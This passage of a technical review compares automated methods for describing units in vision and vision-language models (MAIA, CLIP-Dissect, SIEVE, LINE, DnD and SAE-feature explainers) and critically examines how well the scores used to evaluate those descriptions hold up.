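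Each cell below gives the average activation on matching images, then on unrelated ones. CLIP-Dissect is an earlier method that chooses a label from a list of candidate concepts.

| Source of the description | ResNet-152 | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 2.99 / 1.42 | 2.79 / 1.74 | 1.03 / −0.32 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.37 / 1.14 | 3.36 / 1.55 | 0.44 / −0.20 |
| MAIA | 3.50 / 1.33 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 1.93 / −0.22 |
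| Human experts | 4.15 / 1.34 | 3.29 / 1.89 | 1.97 / −0.23 |

MAIA's second figure for DINO is a correction. The paper prints 0.54, but its results for each layer average to −0.22. The human figures for DINO don't match their layer results either. Weighting those results by the number of units sampled gives 2.75 on matching images instead of 1.97, although the right weights are uncertain because people labelled only some of the units.

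MAIA beats MILAN on all three models. Its advantage over CLIP-Dissect is less clear. On matching images, MAIA is slightly ahead for the two convolutional networks. But if we subtract the activation on unrelated images, CLIP-Dissect is slightly ahead on both (2.23 to 2.17 for ResNet-152 and 1.81 to 1.66 for CLIP). MAIA does much better than CLIP-Dissect on DINO, and nearly all of that lead comes from the ninth layer.

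MAIA's descriptions also predict little about unit activations in early layers, which the averages hide. In the last block of ResNet-152, images matching MAIA's descriptions produced an average activation of 7.10, compared with 1.74 for unrelated images. In the first block of CLIP, the figures were 2.10 and 2.07. Human descriptions did no better in that block, and in the first block of ResNet-152, images matching the human descriptions activated the units less than unrelated images did. Early units often respond to edges and textures, which are probably hard to isolate by prompting an image generator.

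In a further test, participants read a description of a neuron and chose which of four sets of real ImageNet photographs strongly activated it. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Subject model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

This may be the more informative comparison, because all three methods described the same 25 neurons per model and no image generator was involved. MAIA is again clearly better than MILAN, but the experts did better than MAIA every time. The paper's claim that MAIA is often on par with experts looks somewhat overstated on this evidence.

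### Neurons with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so the team also built about 85 synthetic ones. Each is a small program that responds like a neuron to a concept the team chose in advance. An object detector called Grounded DINO (unrelated to the subject model, despite the name) searches an image for the concept. Its confidence serves as the activation, and a second model, SAM, outlines the region. The agent gets the same kind of output as from a real neuron. The exemplars come from CC3M, a large set of captioned images.

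Some synthetic neurons respond to a single concept, such as stripes, and others respond to either of two, such as trains or instruments. Conditional neurons respond to a concept only when another is present, so a "dog, given a leash" neuron responds to dogs only in pictures that also have a leash. Conditional neurons are a good test of an experimenting agent. A picture of a dog without a leash would show that the label "dogs" is wrong, which would be easy to miss from the exemplars because they would all contain dogs.

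The team then hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge which of two descriptions was closer to the true answer. For a neuron that responds to tails, for example, a judge might choose between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". Judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time, and human experts' descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time. They were nearly evenly split between MAIA and the experts, choosing MAIA 53% of the time.

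MAIA can therefore find the right answer when there is a simple one. This may not carry over fully to real neurons, because a synthetic neuron can respond only to things the detector can find. Rott Shaham and colleagues note that this leaves out edge detection and more abstract patterns, such as the wheel-and-spoke shape that flowers share with bicycle tyres. Every synthetic neuron also has a short correct description by design, which many real neurons may lack.

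### How much do the experiments add?

To find out which tools matter, the team removed some of them and rescored the units that people had labelled. These are the average activations on matching images:

| Subject model | Exemplars only | Generated images only | DALL-E 3 as the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 | 3.56 | 4.64 |
| CLIP | 2.34 | 3.62 | 4.34 |
| DINO | 1.48 | 1.98 | 1.88 |

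Rott Shaham and colleagues report that neither reduced version did as well as the full system on average. On CLIP, an agent with only exemplars did much worse than one with only generated images, but on ResNet-152 the two did about equally well. Switching to a better image generator, DALL-E 3, helped a lot on the two convolutional networks, which the team takes as a sign that the tools limit the agent's performance. But DALL-E 3 also makes the test images, so some of the gain could come from the agent practising on the same kind of picture used in the test.

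The experiments seem to matter more when two things nearly always occur together in the data. The team tested this with Spawrious, a set of artificial images of four dog breeds. In the training images each breed tends to appear against a particular background, and in the test images the pairings change. A classifier can therefore do well in training by recognising beaches or snow, but then fail on the test images.

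The team trained a small network, ResNet-18, on these images and selected the 50 most informative of its 512 final-layer units. MAIA tested whether each one responded to a single breed regardless of setting, often by trying all four breeds in different environments, and kept 22 units. The team then trained a simple classifier on those units, still using the skewed data.

| Units in the classifier | Number of units | Balanced data? | Test accuracy |
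|---|---|---|---|
| All units (the original network) | 512 | No | 73.1% |
| The 50 most informative | 50 | No | 77.9% |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | No | 70.5% |
| Chosen from MILAN's descriptions | 23 | No | 78.6% |
| Chosen from GPT-4V's descriptions of exemplars | 23 | No | 69.0% |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | No | 83.7% |
| Chosen by a statistical method | 22 | Yes | 86.5% |

GPT-4V did no better than chance when it worked from exemplars alone. When it could run experiments, it chose units that raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points over the original network. This is the paper's best evidence for experimenting. Experiments help here for the same reason as with the bow tie. If corgis are nearly always on beaches in the data, the top images for a corgi unit and a beach unit will look alike.

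The agent had some help from its prompt, which listed the breeds and environments and included a warning that a unit might depend on something other than the dog. The prompt did not include which background went with which breed. The paper reports a single accuracy figure for MAIA, with no range over repeated runs.

The other application was a search for biases in ResNet-152. The unit was the network's output for a class, such as "labrador retriever", and the agent looked for images of that class with unusually low scores. It found that the network was likely to misclassify black labradors, which suggests a bias toward yellow ones. For some classes, such as flagpoles, it found no sign of bias. The team calls the search exploratory and says it finds only broad kinds of failure. They don't report how many of the suspected biases were real.

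### Where the agent goes wrong

Some errors come from the tools. InstructPix2Pix sometimes removes the wrong object or changes too much of the picture, and Stable Diffusion has trouble with requests for things like a flagpole without a flag. The agent's instructions therefore tell it to ask for "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt" instead of "remove the bowtie". This helps, but the agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from a bad edit.

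Other errors come from the agent's reasoning. In one case, the agent generated an underwater image that activated the neuron more than any exemplar had, then stopped experimenting and wrote a description that was far too specific to that image. This may be partly due to the prompt's instruction to update hypotheses only when activations are higher than before, even though an image that should activate the neuron and doesn't can be just as informative.

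Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that people still need to supervise MAIA, mainly to catch confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from too few images. They also warn that a model may still have problems even if a search finds none.

### What others can use

The published version of MAIA depends on proprietary models. GPT-4V runs the experiments, and the evaluation also uses GPT-4 and DALL-E 3. MAIA's code and its default image generator and editor are open, so other groups have rerun and adapted the system.

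Replacing GPT-4V with an open model was difficult at first. The MIT team tried the open LLaVA-Next and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was free to use but not open. Both tended to caption the images instead of revising their hypotheses, and both copied examples from the instructions. Gemini once reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat picture that nobody had generated. LLaVA-Next often wrote code that would not run, and it could take only one image at a time.

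*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) had similar trouble with three more open models, including Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o instead. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapted MAIA's tools for an agent that can run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another proprietary model. All the open models in these trials date from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about what current open models can do.

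*AnyBottle* (2026) includes a shortened MAIA prompt for vision-language models that people run on their own machines, with context windows of about 32,000 tokens. The unit being explained can be a neuron or a concept from a sparse autoencoder. The agent has to conclude after 25 rounds, and it gives a confidence from 0 to 100 with its answer.

Cost is a further obstacle to describing a whole model. In *Beyond Top Activations*, MAIA cost about $65 for 100 neurons of ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 neurons of ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. These prices include second attempts at neurons for which the first run produced no description, roughly 10 in ResNet-50 and 20 in ViT-B-16. ViT-B-16 has 36,864 MLP neurons, so describing them all at that rate would cost around $43,000. A local model would avoid the API fees, but each neuron would still need many rounds of image generation.

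This may be why nobody seems to have released MAIA's descriptions in bulk. The project page, MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), has a browser for reading individual experiments. The MIT CSAIL group's publication list links to a dataset for FIND, an earlier benchmark, but not to one for MAIA. Someone who wants to know what a particular vision neuron responds to will usually have to run the agent themselves.

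## Other ways of describing vision units, and how they are checked

Most other methods for describing vision units are simpler than MAIA, and they differ mainly in how they produce the description. Some pick it from a list, some use a captioning model trained on descriptions of units, and the more recent ones tend to prompt a general language model.

### Picking words from a list

Network Dissection, from 2017, was perhaps the first automated method for naming neurons in vision models, according to Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. It relies on Broden, a collection of images with labels for individual pixels. The method marks the pixels where a unit's activation is above a threshold and compares them with the pixels that belong to each labelled concept. The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest intersection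 over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of pixels where the unit is active, and $C$ is the set of pixels that show the concept. If a unit is active on 100 pixels and lamps cover 150, with 50 in common, the score for "lamp" is 50/200, or 0.25.

A unit that detects something outside Broden's 1,200 or so labels will get the wrong name, however well the matching works. Later methods loosened this restriction. Compositional Explanations joins labels into phrases such as "cat OR dog", which helps describe polysemantic units. INVERT uses the class names of an ordinary labelled dataset, so it doesn't require anyone to outline objects in the images.

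CLIP-Dissect, from 2023, describes vision units without labelled images. CLIP gives a picture and its caption similar vectors, so the cosine similarity between an image's vector and a word's vector can replace a human label. CLIP-Dissect picks the word whose similarities across a set of images best match the unit's activations. Changing the vocabulary only requires a new word list, and a common choice is 3,000 everyday words.

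Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, keep the fixed list but test each word before accepting it. Their method, SIEVE, has three steps:

1. **Select.** SIEVE divides the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations by the median. If the ratio is below 10, the neuron has no clear preference, and the method leaves it out. Otherwise it takes the 20 most active images.
2. **Hypothesize.** It crops each image to the most active region and groups similar crops, because one neuron may respond to several things. For each group, it keeps the two concepts on the list with the highest average CLIP similarity to the crops.
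3. **Verify.** Stable Diffusion generates images of each concept. The activation rate is the share of them that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of real photographs do. SIEVE discards concepts with a below-average rate.

The top images for neuron 162 of a ResNet-18 suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The first concept had an activation rate of 0.26 and the second 0.98, so only the second was kept.

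### Captioners and prompted models

MILAN, from 2022, generates its own phrases to describe what a unit's exemplars share. Its developers collected human-written descriptions of what vision units respond to, released as the dataset MILANNOTATIONS, and trained a small captioning network on them.

Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) needs no training because it connects existing models. A captioning model describes crops of the images that most activate a unit, and a language model condenses the captions into candidate labels. An image generator then makes pictures of each candidate, and the method chooses the label whose pictures activate the unit most. The original version used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the language model, but an open model such as Llama can replace it.

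It's unclear whether cropping helps. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) attributes vague DnD labels, such as "various perched creatures", to cropping, because a crop can leave the captioner with a fragment it can't interpret. SIEVE, however, crops its images to stop the background from misleading CLIP.

### LINE's search for a better label

DnD goes through its steps once, while LINE repeats them. In each new round, LINE's language model is given a list of the concepts it has already guessed and the activation each one produced. It never receives the images themselves.

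The scoreboard starts with ten class names from ImageNet: the five whose photographs activate the neuron most, and five random ones. Then the loop begins:

1. Llama 3.1 8B reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept. If "strawberry" and "cherry" both did well, it might try "red fruit".
2. Stable Diffusion XL generates five pictures of the concept, with varied angles and lighting.
3. The subject model processes the pictures, and LINE records the neuron's activation on each.
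4. The average activation becomes the concept's score and goes on the scoreboard.

After ten rounds, Llama gets the top three concepts and proposes a broader one that might cover them all. LINE scores this one too and returns the highest-scoring concept overall.

One neuron's initial labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The search found "weightlifting", which scored higher than either. The broader suggestion, "table-based exercise", scored lower.

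The starting list still matters a lot. A concept generated by Llama scores highest for only about a quarter of neurons on average, so most neurons end up with an ImageNet class name. LINE also failed on a feature for graduation clothes, apparently because none of the initial class names were related to it. Since the method searches for the single highest score, it may explore only one of the things a polysemantic neuron responds to.

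LINE's code is public, and both of its generative models have open weights, so it avoids the dependence on proprietary models that limits MAIA. Running it on a whole model takes a lot of computing time, though, and image generation accounts for 88% of that time.

### Which scores are reliable?

A good description fits the images that activate a unit and doesn't fit the others. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the description, and precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the unit. Many common scores measure only one of these. For example, showing people a unit's top images and asking whether a label suits them measures only recall.

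*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets, with a test set of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that responds to all images of pets and no others, the labels "pet" and "animal" have the same recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same precision. Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU, which here counts whole images instead of pixels.

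The team turned this into two sanity checks for the scores. Both start from a label that describes a unit well. The missing labels test randomly removes half of the images that count as fitting the label, and the extra labels test randomly adds others until there are twice as many. Either change makes the label worse, so the score should fall. Only five of 18 scores fell reliably in both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve).

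Most failures happen because units are rarely active. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on 10 photographs of cats and 0 on 9,990 other photographs. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the average activation on images that fit the label minus the average on the rest, so "cats" scores 5. If half of the cats are black, the label "black cats" scores almost the same, because the average on matching images is still 5 and the average on the rest rises to only 0.0025. Correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71, which better reflects that the label misses half of what the unit responds to.

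This affects some of the evidence for MAIA, whose main evaluation used a score much like MAD, and it also affects scores for text units. Correlation passes both tests when the inputs are a random sample, but not when half of them come from the top of the unit's range. OpenAI sampled inputs this way for its neuron descriptions, and Transluce's test excerpts are even more lopsided, which favours descriptions that are too broad.

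Tests with generated images tend to have the opposite bias, because they assume the prompt lists everything in the picture. If the label is "wheels", a picture generated from the prompt "a red bus" may count as an image without wheels. A unit that responds to wheels will also respond to the bus, which lowers the correct label's score.

The team also compared the scores on units with known labels, mainly neurons in the final layer of a classifier, each of which stands for a class. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, with a result of 0.88 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.70 for MAD and 0.67 for recall.

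Similarity under CLIP is a weak test for other reasons. Some researchers compare a label with the unit's top images. This can't separate concepts that usually occur together, such as a breed of dog and its usual background, and it leaves out images on which the unit is inactive. It's also circular for a method like CLIP-Dissect, which used CLIP to choose the label. Other researchers compare the label with the name of the correct class, but this only works for units whose correct class is known. The scores can also be close together, as in Ji and colleagues' results for the final layer of ResNet-50, where Network Dissection gets 0.71 and the best method gets 0.79.

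A model like CLIP can still be useful for labelling images. SigLIP, a newer one, can estimate how well a label fits each image in a dataset, and researchers can then correlate these estimates with the unit's activations. A label that is too broad scores lower because many of the images it fits don't activate the unit.

### How the methods compare

Human labels would be better than SigLIP's, but calculating the correlation requires a label for every image, which would cost about $600 per description. The crowdsourced study by Oikarinen and colleagues, also circulated as *Beyond Top Activations*, reduced the cost to $0.72.

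Most of the saving comes from choosing which images to show people. The team used SigLIP to estimate which images would affect the correlation most, typically those that activate the unit and contain the concept. They sampled these more often and gave them less weight in the final calculation to compensate. Two people checked each of 90 images per description.

These raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 10 of 10,000 images contain a concept, that error rate would produce roughly 1,300 false positives. The team therefore combined the ratings using Bayes' rule, starting from a 1% chance that any given image contains the concept.

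The table gives average correlations for neurons in late layers of two ImageNet models. The study covered 100 neurons per model, and people rated only the five methods that had done well with SigLIP. Linear Explanations normally describes a unit as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but here it could use only one concept.

| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, people | ViT-B-16, SigLIP | ViT-B-16, people |
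|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| DnD | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | – | 0.03 | – |
| MILAN | 0.09 | – | 0.02 | – |

These correlations are low even for the best method, so a single short label leaves most of the variation in a neuron's activation unexplained.

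Linear Explanations scores highest in every column, although it picks its words from a fixed list. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it was the only method fitted to the whole range of activations, while the others focus on the highest ones. MAIA and DnD can produce more precise descriptions, but their quality varies more between neurons. The team expects methods based on language models to do better on SAE features, because the images that activate those features most are probably more representative. The low scores for Network Dissection and MILAN on ViT-B-16 are partly unfair, since both were designed for units with an activation map over the image, whereas these neurons each have a single value.

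LINE is too recent to be in this study. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested it mainly on CoSy, a benchmark that generates images from each label and compares how strongly the neuron activates on them and on control images. They report AUC, the probability that an image of the concept activates the neuron more than a control image does. They also correlated activations with SigLIP's similarities. Each cell below gives the mean AUC and then the mean correlation over 100 neurons.

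| Subject model and training data | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 / 0.057 | 0.90 / 0.041 | 0.85 / 0.047 | 0.77 / 0.044 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 / 0.051 | 0.89 / 0.029 | 0.80 / 0.020 | 0.85 / 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 / 0.081 | 0.87 / 0.033 | 0.88 / 0.048 | 0.85 / 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 / 0.036 | 0.89 / 0.024 | 0.84 / 0.016 | 0.84 / 0.057 |
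| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.94 / 0.026 | 0.74 / 0.007 | 0.79 / 0.023 | 0.64 / 0.008 |
| DINOv3 | 0.94 / 0.032 | 0.76 / 0.009 | 0.76 / 0.024 | 0.62 / 0.011 |

LINE has the highest AUC everywhere, but AUC fails the sanity checks, as Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge. LINE also chose its labels using pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, the generator that CoSy uses. When the team switched LINE to a different generator, its CoSy scores dropped but stayed above the baselines.

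The correlations are more trustworthy, and LINE's lead is smaller on them. DnD does better than LINE on both models trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes. A bug in DnD's code affected its results on the two transformers, ViT-B/16 and DINOv3, so its scores on those models are weak evidence of how well the method works.

The correlations are also much lower than in the crowdsourced study, which is odd. CLIP-Dissect gets 0.19 in that study on the last layer before ResNet-50's classifier, but 0.033 here on what seems to be the same layer. DnD ranks below CLIP-Dissect in one study and above it in the other. The two teams may have turned SigLIP's output into labels in different ways. Until someone explains these differences, LINE's advantage over the older methods is uncertain. Nobody seems to have compared LINE with Linear Explanations.

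SIEVE's headline result needs even more care. On ResNet-50, its concepts have an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, 51% for DnD and 46% for MILAN. But Ji and colleagues calculate this average after discarding concepts with low rates, and they don't say whether they did the same for the other methods. Without this verification step, SIEVE's rate is 73%. Even that may be inflated, because SIEVE also leaves out neurons with no clear preference. The activation rate also favours narrow concepts, because it is a form of precision.

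In the final layer, where the correct label for each unit is its class name, SIEVE and CLIP-Dissect are almost tied. With the list of common words, the CLIP similarity to the correct name is 0.791 for SIEVE and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect. With Broden's labels, CLIP-Dissect is slightly ahead.

### Scoring descriptions of SAE features

These comparisons all concern neurons, whereas *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, looks at SAE features. It adapts EleutherAI's detection test to images by having a model judge which new images show the described concept, and calls the result semantic label quality.

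The measure was checked on concepts whose correct labels were known, such as attributes of computer-generated faces. The correct labels got an F1 score of 88.2%, and labels written by the explainer got 85.2%. The correct labels don't reach 100% because the directions in the model don't match the attributes perfectly.

The team then varied how they presented the examples to the explainer, GPT-4.1. Besides the faces, they used satellite images and microscope images of tissue. Random guessing would score about 50%.

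| What varied | Faces | Tissue | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 example | 48.2% | 64.3% | 63.4% |
| 24 examples | 60.9% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Examples combined into two grids | 59.9% | 67.9% | 69.4% |
| Examples as separate images | 56.1% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Only the most active images | 64.1% | 63.6% | 65.0% |
| Best cut-off for activation | 65.0% (80th percentile) | 69.9% (40th) | 71.2% (50th) |

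More examples helped on every dataset, but which other choices worked best depended on the images. Grids worked better for faces, perhaps because the faces are aligned and easy to compare. For tissue and satellite images, showing each example separately worked better.

Relying only on the images that most activate a feature can mislead an explainer. The team instead picked images at random from those above an activation cut-off, and a fairly low cut-off worked best for the real datasets. For example, one tissue feature seemed to represent pale staining, but the images that activated it most could be empty slides. An explainer that saw only those would have trouble guessing that the feature is about tissue.

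Meissen and colleagues also tried something close to MAIA's image edits. They trained an image generator to produce two versions of a picture that differ mainly in how strongly they express one feature. With GPT-4.1 as the explainer, using these pairs instead of random inactive images as the contrast raised the score on faces from 65.9% to 67.2%, but lowered it from 68.4% to 60.5% on tissue and from 69.6% to 65.2% on satellite images. The team attributes this to the fact that a generator can remove glasses from a face, but it's hard to say what a picture of open water would look like without the water. The gain on faces didn't hold with the open model Qwen3-VL as the explainer, where random images did better.

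The measure has a weakness, because the test sets contain equal numbers of active and inactive images. Suppose a feature is active on one image in 1,000, and its description fits every active image and 5% of the inactive ones. Precision would be about 95% in a balanced test but about 2% over the whole dataset. The balanced scores are useful for comparing ways of prompting the explainer, but they don't show how often a description would be right when used to search a large collection.

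### What the vision dictionaries include

Open dictionaries for vision models are now easy to find, but most come without descriptions. The broadest set comes from *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025). Its toolkit can read the activations of more than 75 image and video transformers and includes more than 80 sets of trained weights. Among these are SAEs for every layer of the base versions of CLIP and DINO, and transcoders for every layer of CLIP. Each dictionary has 49,152 features. The toolkit can find the images that most activate a feature, but the paper mentions no written descriptions, so the release reaches only the second level of coverage.

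Describing these features may be harder than describing a text model's. Joseph and colleagues found that more than 500 features are active at once on a typical image patch in CLIP, compared with 12 to 74 per token in GPT-2 Small. When they limited the number to 64 or 128, some features still responded to unrelated things. More features may be active in CLIP partly because this version splits an image into only about 50 patches, so each patch has to carry a lot of information.

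Prisma also supports the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator, and an existing dictionary for that encoder. People have used the dictionary to steer the images Kandinsky generates. An extreme number of the dictionary's features, over 122,000, are active on the token that summarises the whole image.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 24,576 features for CLIP and DINOv2, and published code and interactive demos. They interpreted the features by hand, from the images that activated each one most strongly. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest feature in DINOv2 also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but its top images in ImageNet were of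 lamps, so "Brazil" would have been a bad description of it.

Stevens and colleagues can also test an interpretation by changing the model's activations, which MAIA doesn't do. They encode an image's activations with the SAE, change one feature, decode the result, add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and run the rest of the model as usual. If suppressing a supposed "sand" feature removes sand from the model's map of a scene and changes nothing else, the description is probably right about what the feature does. But the paper names features only as examples and doesn't present a description dataset. A public web explorer for another CLIP dictionary likewise shows each feature's top images, and visitors have to work out what the images have in common.

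Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, found a way to check features without writing descriptions. They used WordNet, a tree of concepts in which "corgi" comes under "dog". For each DINOv2 feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. Coverage is the share of the category's classes that activate the feature:

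$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{classes that activate the feature}}{\text{all ImageNet classes in the category}}$$

A feature that responds to every kind of whale in ImageNet and nothing else has a coverage of 1, and "whales" would be a reasonable label for it. Of 491,520 features across all 40 layers, 479 had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of an equal number of random directions. The category names could therefore serve as labels for about 0.1% of the features. Many of the others may still be meaningful, since ImageNet's classes are mostly kinds of object, and its hierarchy doesn't group them by properties such as texture or country.

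## Features in models that take both images and text

Most open vision-language models combine an image encoder, such as CLIP's, with a language model already trained on text. Once the two are combined, a single feature can be active on both words and regions of a picture, so a description written from only one kind of input may be wrong about the other.

### How an image enters the model

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, describe the design that LLaVA, a widely studied family of open models, uses. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each. For example, an image of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into 14-pixel squares, gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. A small network called the projector, $P$, converts each patch vector $v$ to the size of the language model's residual stream, and the results go in front of the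 text tokens $t$:

$$X = [P(v_1), \ldots, P(v_n),\; t_1, \ldots, t_m]$$

The language model then processes patches and words with the same layers, and an SAE on the residual stream applies the same formula at every position. A feature is active on both a patch of fur and the word "dog" if the vectors at both positions have a large enough component along the direction the feature detects.

Because attention lets each position take in information only from earlier ones, activations on the image patches can't depend on a question that follows them. Attention heads can move information from the image to the words of the question, so a feature can respond to the image either on the patches or on a later word.

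### A feature labelled "the word dog"

Suppose that an explainer worked only from text, and that the feature was active on "dog" in every excerpt. It writes "the word dog", and the label scores well on more text. Once the model gets pictures, that label could turn out to be right, too narrow, or only half of the story:

| Test input | Where the feature is active | Better label |
|---|---|---|
| A dog, with the request "Describe this image" | The dog's patches | Dogs, in words or pictures |
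| A street sign reading "DOG", with the same request | The letters | The word "dog", typed or photographed |
| A carpet, with the same request | The carpet | The word "dog" OR carpets |
| A cat, with the question "Is there a dog here?" | Only the word in the question | The word "dog" |

A label that fits a feature's activity on text could miss most of its activity overall, because image positions usually outnumber text positions. In the 50,000 image questions that Naghashyar and colleagues used for training, 28.4 million of the 31.6 million positions were image patches. If a feature were active on 1% of those text positions, always on the word "dog", and on 1% of the image positions, always on carpet, the label "dog" would fit all of its activity on text but explain only a tenth of its total activity.

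Some features respond to both text and images. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that Anthropic found it with an SAE trained only on text.

The term "cross-modal" can also be used in a weaker sense, for features that respond to different forms of text. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found a feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that is active on prose about eyes in several languages, on the eyes of a face made of keyboard characters, and on SVG code that draws eyes. An "@" activates it only after enough earlier lines to suggest a face. All of these inputs are text, so the result doesn't show how the feature would respond to a photograph.

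### How much do words and pictures share?

Rajaram and colleagues tested whether features in LLaVA-NeXT 7B have the same meaning in text and images, using dictionaries trained on both the images and the captions of a large dataset. They sampled 25 features from each of five layers. For each feature, human raters looked at the text and image activations separately, wrote an interpretation of each (or called it uninterpretable), and then judged whether the two matched. They judged more features to match in later layers, although the team describes the text and image representations as quite disjoint overall.

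This overlap may matter little in the later layers. When the team set all the image positions to zero after layer 12, the model's descriptions of pictures stayed about as coherent as before, apparently because the necessary information had already moved from the patches to the text positions. A text label could therefore fit the patches well in a late layer and still describe activity that has little effect on the answer.

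In another experiment, the team tried to change what the model said about a picture by adding a vector at the image positions. Vectors computed from pictures worked. For instance, steering a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza" made the model describe a picnic. Vectors computed from the corresponding words did no better than random ones. However, the team used vectors for class names rather than SAE features and studied only one model, so some text-trained features might still transfer.

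Chen, Gallifant and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *Are SAE features from the base model still meaningful to LLaVA?*, which they call work in progress. They applied a text model's SAE to a LLaVA model built on that text model and used the features to classify images. This recovered nearly all of the accuracy of LLaVA's image encoder. But high accuracy doesn't show that the features' labels are correct for images, because a classifier needs only a consistent pattern. A feature labelled "tax law" that was active on every picture of a dog would be very useful for recognising dogs, even though its label would be wrong.

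Researchers can also train the model so that the labels fit. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the projector's training that penalises image tokens which the language model's existing SAE reconstructs badly. This pushes the image tokens towards directions that already have text labels. The matching rate, which measures how accurately the labels of the most active features correspond to things in the image, tripled. Editing those features also removed or replaced objects more successfully than vision-only baselines did. This helps anyone training a new model, but it suggests that text labels fit an ordinary projector's output much less well. Replacing the projector in an existing model would change the model being studied.

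### Describing features from image patches

One team has published descriptions based on what features respond to in pictures. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, used the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision to describe features of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They trained an SAE with 131,072 features on layer 25, using the images and conversations from the model's own fine-tuning data. Their pipeline has four steps:

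1. Run 46,684 images through the model and record each feature's activation on the 576 patches of each image.
2. Take the five images with the highest average activation over all the patches.
3. Black out everything except the most active patches, and ask the explainer what the remaining regions share. It can answer that it is unable to produce a description.
4. Shorten the answer to a phrase, such as "train tracks". Grounding DINO and SAM outline whatever fits the phrase in the images, and the score is the IoU between the outline and the active patches.

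The averaging in the second step favours things that fill the image. An image with an activation of 50 on one patch and 0 on the other 575 averages less than 0.09, so it would rank below an image with an activation of 0.1 on every patch. For a feature that responds to small, distant dogs, the five exemplars might all show something else.

On a subset of 5,000 features, the average IoU was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen images. Descriptions of materials scored highest, at 0.39, and descriptions of colours scored lowest, at 0.10. The random baseline is probably easy to beat, because most features are inactive on most images, which makes the overlap close to zero. The team also calculated the score on the same five images that the explainer had used, so it doesn't show whether a description holds for new images. In a separate check, human experts judged 75% of 60 descriptions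 consistent with the highlighted regions, and GPT-4o judged 89% of 600 consistent.

These labels leave out text, the opposite gap to "the word dog", because the explainer was given only image patches. One feature was active on pictures of chairs. When Zhang and colleagues set it to a high value at every position and asked for a story, the model wrote about a chairman. A feature for keys and keychains led to a story about developing analytics software. "Chair" accurately describes what the first feature responds to in pictures, but would be a poor guide to its effect on text. The feature may be partly about the word "chair", or its direction may have unrelated uses in images and text. Exemplars from text would help distinguish these possibilities.

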